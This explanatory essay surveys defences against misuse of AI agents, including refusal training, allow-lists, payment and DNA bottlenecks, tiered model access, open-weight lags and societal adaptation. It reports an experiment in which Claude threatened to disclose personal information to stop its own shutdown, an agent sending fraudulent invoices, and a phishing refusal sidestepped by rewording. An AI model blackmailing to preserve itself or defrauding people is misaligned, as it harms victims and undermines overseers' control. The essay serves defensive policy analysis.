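A developer can train a model to consider both the purpose of a task and its own plan for doing it, and to refuse if either is harmful. The goal alone is enough reason to refuse a request to destroy humanity. But millions of honest people want to be rich, and a fraudster who asks for help getting rich can leave out "by any means", so the model has to judge the methods for that request.

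Teaching a model to refuse general kinds of wrongdoing should be easier than listing every bad method in advance, because there are far fewer kinds of wrongdoing than ways to commit them. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an Anthropic experiment in which Claude had access to a simulated company's emails and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. When Claude learned that the company planned to shut it down, it threatened to disclose personal information unless the shutdown was cancelled. There would be no reason for a filter to reject the goal, but a model that had learned to refuse blackmail in general could reject the method even if nobody had predicted those particular emails.

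The model still has to recognise what it is doing. The agent that sent strangers $12,350 in invoices described them to itself as legitimate sales. In an example from *Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (Yum, 2024), the user supplied the innocent description. In early 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT for a phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving access to their computers or accounts, and it refused. When she asked instead for a technical support note urging her editor to install a system update, it wrote a convincing one. The purpose was the same, but she hadn't stated it in the second request. Developers have improved their safeguards since, but a user can still hide a purpose by dividing the work among agents that each know only one part.

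Refusal also hurts honest users. Suppose a million people ask an agent to make money, and 100 of them intend fraud. A check that catches 99 percent of the fraudsters and wrongly stops 1 percent of everyone else would stop 99 fraudsters and about 10,000 honest people. A company can reduce these errors by judging particular actions instead of rejecting the whole task, but then it must watch the agent until the task ends.

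### Lists of permitted actions

A list of forbidden actions lets an agent do anything its makers forgot to forbid. An allow-list blocks every action that isn't on it. If its makers leave out a useful action, the agent can't do some task and someone complains, which is a much safer way to discover a mistake.

A bookkeeping agent might be allowed to read invoices, enter them in a ledger and pay any of 30 approved suppliers. It couldn't open a new bank account or write to strangers, even if it thought of a way to profit from doing so. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists narrowing an agent's scope of action and limiting its knowledge to one field among the ways to reduce its danger.

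The evidence for such limits comes mainly from settings with fairly few possible actions, such as the simulated town where a check before every act prevented all the listed crimes. Real tools are much more flexible. A single permitted action, such as "send an email", covers both a birthday greeting and a ransom demand. Permitted actions can also combine in unexpected ways. An agent with 20 permitted actions can put together about 10 trillion different sequences of ten steps, too many for anyone to inspect.

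Narrow entries on a list of permitted actions are safer than broad ones. "Pay one of these 30 suppliers" leaves less room for fraud than "make payments". But narrower entries also make the agent less useful, because it can't switch to a better supplier if it may pay only the old ones. Someone running an agent to misuse it would also write a broad list or none at all, so the list has to be controlled by somebody the agent deals with, such as a bank that lets software check a balance but not add a new recipient.

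### Payments, computing and DNA

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) suggests making harmful uses harder by limiting access to the resources they require, or to whatever the user needs to complete the intended action. Defenders can guard these bottlenecks without knowing an agent's plan, because different methods share them. The bottlenecks vary from one broad goal to another.

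Checks on payments are the most important defence against an agent that seeks money. The agent's user eventually has to receive the proceeds, so a bank can delay a large transfer from a new account and ask where the money came from. This works against many kinds of fraud, including new ones. But it also burdens honest people who lack the right documents or need money quickly, and criminals can look for lax exchanges or recruit people to receive the money for them.

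Large-scale computing is a bottleneck for training the most capable models and for running many thousands of copies of them. A cloud company can identify its customers, limit new ones and disconnect those who cause harm. But the bottleneck weakens as computing gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. By 2022, a company called Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for about 10 percent of that amount. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

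Controlling access to computing power therefore gives defenders more time and limits the scale of misuse, but it can't keep a capability scarce permanently. It also does little against small agents. The Toronto worm's model ran on a single graphics processor, and the worm took over its victims' machines instead of renting any.

Laboratories use DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, for ordinary research. Someone who wanted to build a virus from a published genetic sequence would probably need it too. Many suppliers compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks delay researchers somewhat and reduce their privacy, but they guard one of the few ways a small group might start a harm that spreads by itself.

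Comparing ordered sequences with known organisms relies on a list of forbidden things, so a new sequence with the same effect might pass. A customer could also split an order among several suppliers or make the sequence on a small machine in their own laboratory. Checking the customer helps more against unfamiliar designs because it doesn't depend on recognising the sequence. Neither check stops an agent that pursues destruction without biology, so such bottlenecks protect against the whole goal only if defenders guard every route that could cause ruin.

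### Limits on time, money and authority

A broad goal such as "make me as rich as possible" has no stopping point and no limit on the losses it may cause. Someone other than the user can set both by restricting how long an agent works, how much it spends and what it may decide on its own.

Bengio and colleagues suggest letting an agent plan only a short time ahead, so that it can't devise complex and dangerous plans. A company could also stop every agent after an hour. This would interrupt legitimate projects as well as frauds, and it would help little if the user could start another agent with the first one's notes. To prevent that, the company would have to limit what carries over from one agent to the next, which would hinder long projects most.

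A spending limit is easy to enforce when one company handles the payments. But the harm an agent does can be much larger than its budget. The agent that sent the unwanted invoices needed only $300 to start and billed people for about 40 times as much. A better limit would also cover the money an agent requests from others. It would have to apply to each person rather than each agent, because someone running 1,000 agents, each limited to $100 a day, could spend $100,000 a day.

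Limits on authority require an agent to ask before it does something serious. The reviewer's workload may be manageable if a person has to approve only irreversible actions, which were rare in Anthropic's sample of tool calls. Too many requests make an agent useless, though, and a tired reviewer may approve everything. A series of reversible steps might also do lasting harm without triggering a request.

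A malicious user would approve a harmful action, so the second approval has to come from someone else, such as someone at the bank that moves the money or the laboratory that fills the order. That person usually knows only part of the plan. Requiring their approval still helps when the action would be dangerous whatever its purpose, such as shipping a pathogen to an unknown address.

### One model with two levels of access

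Companies can also vary what a model will do depending on who is using it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the release of one underlying model in two forms on 9 November. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos through verification programmes. A verified hospital could use Claude Mythos to look for flaws in its own systems without the same help being available to everyone.

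For agents, Gardhouse and colleagues find restricted access and staged release more promising than filters. A company can give a powerful model to a few organisations, look for signs of misuse and admit more users once it has evidence of safe use. This delays some legitimate researchers and excludes others, particularly those without a well-known employer to vouch for them. Restricted release also gives the company no control over how a customer with access builds the model into an agent.

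Restrictions can also end quickly. Anthropic at first considered this class of model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient, and it gave access to only a handful of organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months later. A jailbreak technique then prompted US export controls. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reports that the models were available again by 1 July with a new classifier, a program that detects forbidden requests. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

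That correction was fast, but it addressed one technique, and somebody who kept trying might still get through. Anthropic could prevent this by noticing the first few failed attempts and closing the account, which it can do only because the model runs on computers it controls.

Yum doubts that anyone can reserve powerful AI for responsible users. Hackers and insiders can steal software, and malicious people can behave well until they get access. A well-meaning organisation can also make mistakes or trust an impostor. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama model, which leaked online one week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

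Even perfect verification would solve only part of the problem, because the extra safeguards in Fable cover two dangerous fields and an agent can defraud people without help in either. Restricted access therefore works better against the most destructive methods than against the full range of ways to make money.

### Models that nobody can recall

Safeguards inside a model depend on someone keeping control of it. Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams with access to a model's files can remove some safeguards cheaply. When a company discovers a new form of misuse, it can correct its own service that day, but it can't correct the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. After each open-weight release, misusers will therefore always have at least that model's capabilities.

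The best open-weight models are still behind the best closed ones. Researchers usually measure the gap as the time since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and it grew by a day every day afterwards because no better open-weight model appeared.

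Other estimates depend on the abilities tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate results for general and cyber capabilities, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives the British government's estimate for cyber. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models* combines 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and others with private ones.

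| Estimate | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, undated | General, public questions | 4 to 6 months |
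| Same | General, private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The gap on private questions may be larger because developers can train models on public ones, deliberately or by accident. If so, the smaller estimates understate how far open-weight models lag behind. Raschka points out that companies also have private models better than anything they have released, which may make the gap larger.

Mozilla found that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. With a gap of 4.4 months, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch AI estimated the general gap at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so it hasn't been shrinking steadily.

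When a closed model shows a dangerous new ability, defenders have perhaps three to ten months before anyone can download a model with the same ability and no working safeguards. During that time, they can use the closed model to find the weaknesses that misusers will later look for. This makes restricted release more valuable, because a temporary restriction can protect people permanently if defenders repair the weaknesses before it ends.

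Some preparations take about as long as the gap, and others may take longer. Anthropic and OpenAI may need almost seven months to switch their own systems to new cryptographic algorithms, and a town's water company may need years. Outsiders may take longer to catch up than the table shows, because the two companies found the weaknesses in the old algorithms with unreleased models, but defenders can't count on having that extra time.

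It is already too late to withhold some abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at about $1,000 per release. No change to the model's safeguards can now take that ability away from the people who have it, so Firefox's makers would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

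Stopping the release of open-weight models would also sacrifice benefits. Mozilla's examples include speech models for te reo Māori, which has little commercial market, and a phone app that diagnoses cassava disease for East African farmers without an internet connection. Open models also distribute power, which matters if there is a danger of a small group keeping the best AI to itself. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it. A ban would not remove existing copies.

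### When obedience helps the wrong person

Most users want an agent that understands what they mean and reliably does it. Yum argues in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* that progress towards such agents also makes misuse easier. His argument concerns language agents, which combine a language model with text files that record the agent's beliefs, goals and plans. Supporters hope these agents will be easier to align because people can state goals in ordinary words and read the agent's reasoning.

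Yum accepts this for the sake of argument but points out that it would also help people with harmful aims. He expects more of them to build harmful systems and thinks the damage will probably outweigh the benefits. Malicious users can act at once, while a developer of a cancer test must first satisfy regulators. Some harms are irreversible, but no benefit guarantees permanent safety.

An improvement in reliability that seems small to an honest user can matter a lot to a criminal. If a plan has 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 8 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds about 61 percent of the time.

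One objection is that misaligned AI is dangerous even when its user means well, so malicious users add little danger. Yum replies that accidents are often harmless, as when a program meant to write Christmas carols produces nonsense, while an obedient agent with a destructive user will try to cause destruction every time. He also argues that making an agent's plans readable could encourage criminals, because they would worry less about the agent doing something unexpected.

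The argument is convincing about the direction of the effect but much less convincing about its size. Defenders also get more reliable agents, and they far outnumber attackers. Yum calls his comparison of benefits and harms speculative and doesn't conclude that people should abandon language agents.

Developers can reduce the conflict by training an agent to follow its user only within limits that the user can't change. An employee can be very reliable and still refuse to forge a signature. Yum doubts that such limits will survive hacking and jailbreaks, and with an open-weight model, the user controls the limits too. The limits can work when a company keeps control of the model, but the company then decides what everybody else's agents may do. If it abuses that position, the agents' obedience to it becomes dangerous.

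### Bengio's proposal for AI that does not act

In 2023, Bengio warned that almost anyone might one day give an agent a catastrophic goal. He and his colleagues later proposed building Scientist AI, a powerful AI that has no goals. One part would generate theories to explain what people have observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Its answers would be probabilities, so it could express uncertainty instead of guessing confidently. It would not act in the world or try to please its users.

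The team proposes several ways to keep goals from developing unnoticed. One is to train the system towards a fixed objective that doesn't depend on its dealings with the world. Another, meant to address self-fulfilling predictions, is to ask the AI what would happen in an imagined world where it did not exist. Voters may react to an AI's election forecast, so an AI with a hidden preference could otherwise use the forecast to influence the result.

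Bengio and colleagues hope that scientists could use Scientist AI to speed up research without handing control to an agent. They accept that others may build agents anyway, so they also propose using it as a guardrail. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm in that context, and block it if the probability exceeded a limit that people had chosen. The guardrail could block a harmful method it had never encountered if it could predict the consequences.

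Small risks could still add up over many actions. The guardrail would therefore have to assess the whole plan as well as each action, but the user might reveal only part of the plan.

A more basic objection is that a user could turn a predictor without goals into part of an agent. They could ask which action would be most likely to make them rich, carry it out, describe the result and ask again. A simple program could do this automatically. The predictor would still have no goal, but the program and predictor together would behave as if they had one. Bengio's team proposes withholding answers that would influence the world unethically. This could help, but it again requires recognising a harmful purpose from a single question.

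The proposal also has to compete with agents that are already useful. Bengio and colleagues observe that leading companies are focusing on systems that plan and act by themselves. A company that sells only predictions may lose customers to one that sells agents to carry out tasks. Their paper argues for a research plan and doesn't test a finished system. Even if the plan succeeds, someone who wants to misuse AI can use an ordinary agent without the guardrail. The guardrail would then protect other people only if banks, laboratories and cloud companies used it to judge the requests they received.

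### Adapting society to misuse

Bernardi and colleagues assume that dangerous capabilities will spread, and ask how society can reduce the resulting harm. They compare this to adapting to climate change, which reduces the damage from warming that people fail to prevent. Societies have adapted to other technologies too. In Britain, speed limits and road safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths, although people kept driving.

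"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into three kinds, according to when it takes effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy reduces the damage after it succeeds. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff to steal secret designs. The company can avoid some attacks by keeping staff contact details private, and defend itself by requiring a second person to approve access to the designs. As a remedy, it can keep false documents among the real ones, so a thief doesn't know which to trust.

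If N people attempt a harm, each succeeds with probability p, and each success causes an average loss L, the expected total loss is N × p × L. With 1,000 attempts, a 10 percent success rate and an average loss of $10,000, the total is $1 million. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the average loss, the total falls to $125,000. None of these measures has to be very good, and none requires taking AI away from the people misusing it.

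Remedies can help people recover if an attempt to cause ruin partly succeeds, but they can't undo ruin itself, so adaptation has to rely mainly on avoidance and defence. How much adaptation helps therefore depends heavily on the goal, as some possible measures show.

| Broad goal | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make me as rich as possible | Identity checks on payment accounts | Delays on large transfers | Refunds, insurance and frozen funds |
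| Destroy humanity | Limits on access to dangerous materials | Clean indoor air, fast vaccines and isolated control systems | Recovery from a partial success only |
| Keep me in power | Laws against AI that is loyal to one person | Command divided among people who can refuse | Courts and elections, if they still work |

Adaptation suits the first goal best. Most frauds are survivable, and people can compensate the victims and learn which checks failed. Even when an agent invents a new fraud, it causes a familiar kind of loss. But a refund doesn't undo every injury, and insurance spreads the cost over honest customers. If attempts multiply faster than p and L fall, total losses still grow.

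Measures against destruction can also work without anyone foreseeing the method. Clean indoor air would slow an airborne disease whether it came from an AI agent, an accident or nature. A water plant with manual controls can keep running after many kinds of cyberattack. These measures are worth having for ordinary disasters, so the case for them doesn't depend on an exact estimate of the risk from AI. But each covers only one class of harm, and an agent could look for a class that none of them covers.

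The hardest part is paying for protection before a disaster, which Bernardi and colleagues call proactive adaptation and Wildavsky called anticipation. Even Anthropic and OpenAI sped up their switch to new cryptographic algorithms only after finding specific weaknesses in the old ones. Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism about misuse depends partly on society building the capacity to recover in time.

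Adaptation is weakest against a ruler who uses AI to stay in power. A bank that loses money wants to improve its defences, but a ruler who controls the army, the courts and the AI systems they use can prevent everyone else from adapting. Most useful measures would have to be in place before the ruler instructed the AI, and would have to bind people who are still popular and have so far done nothing wrong.
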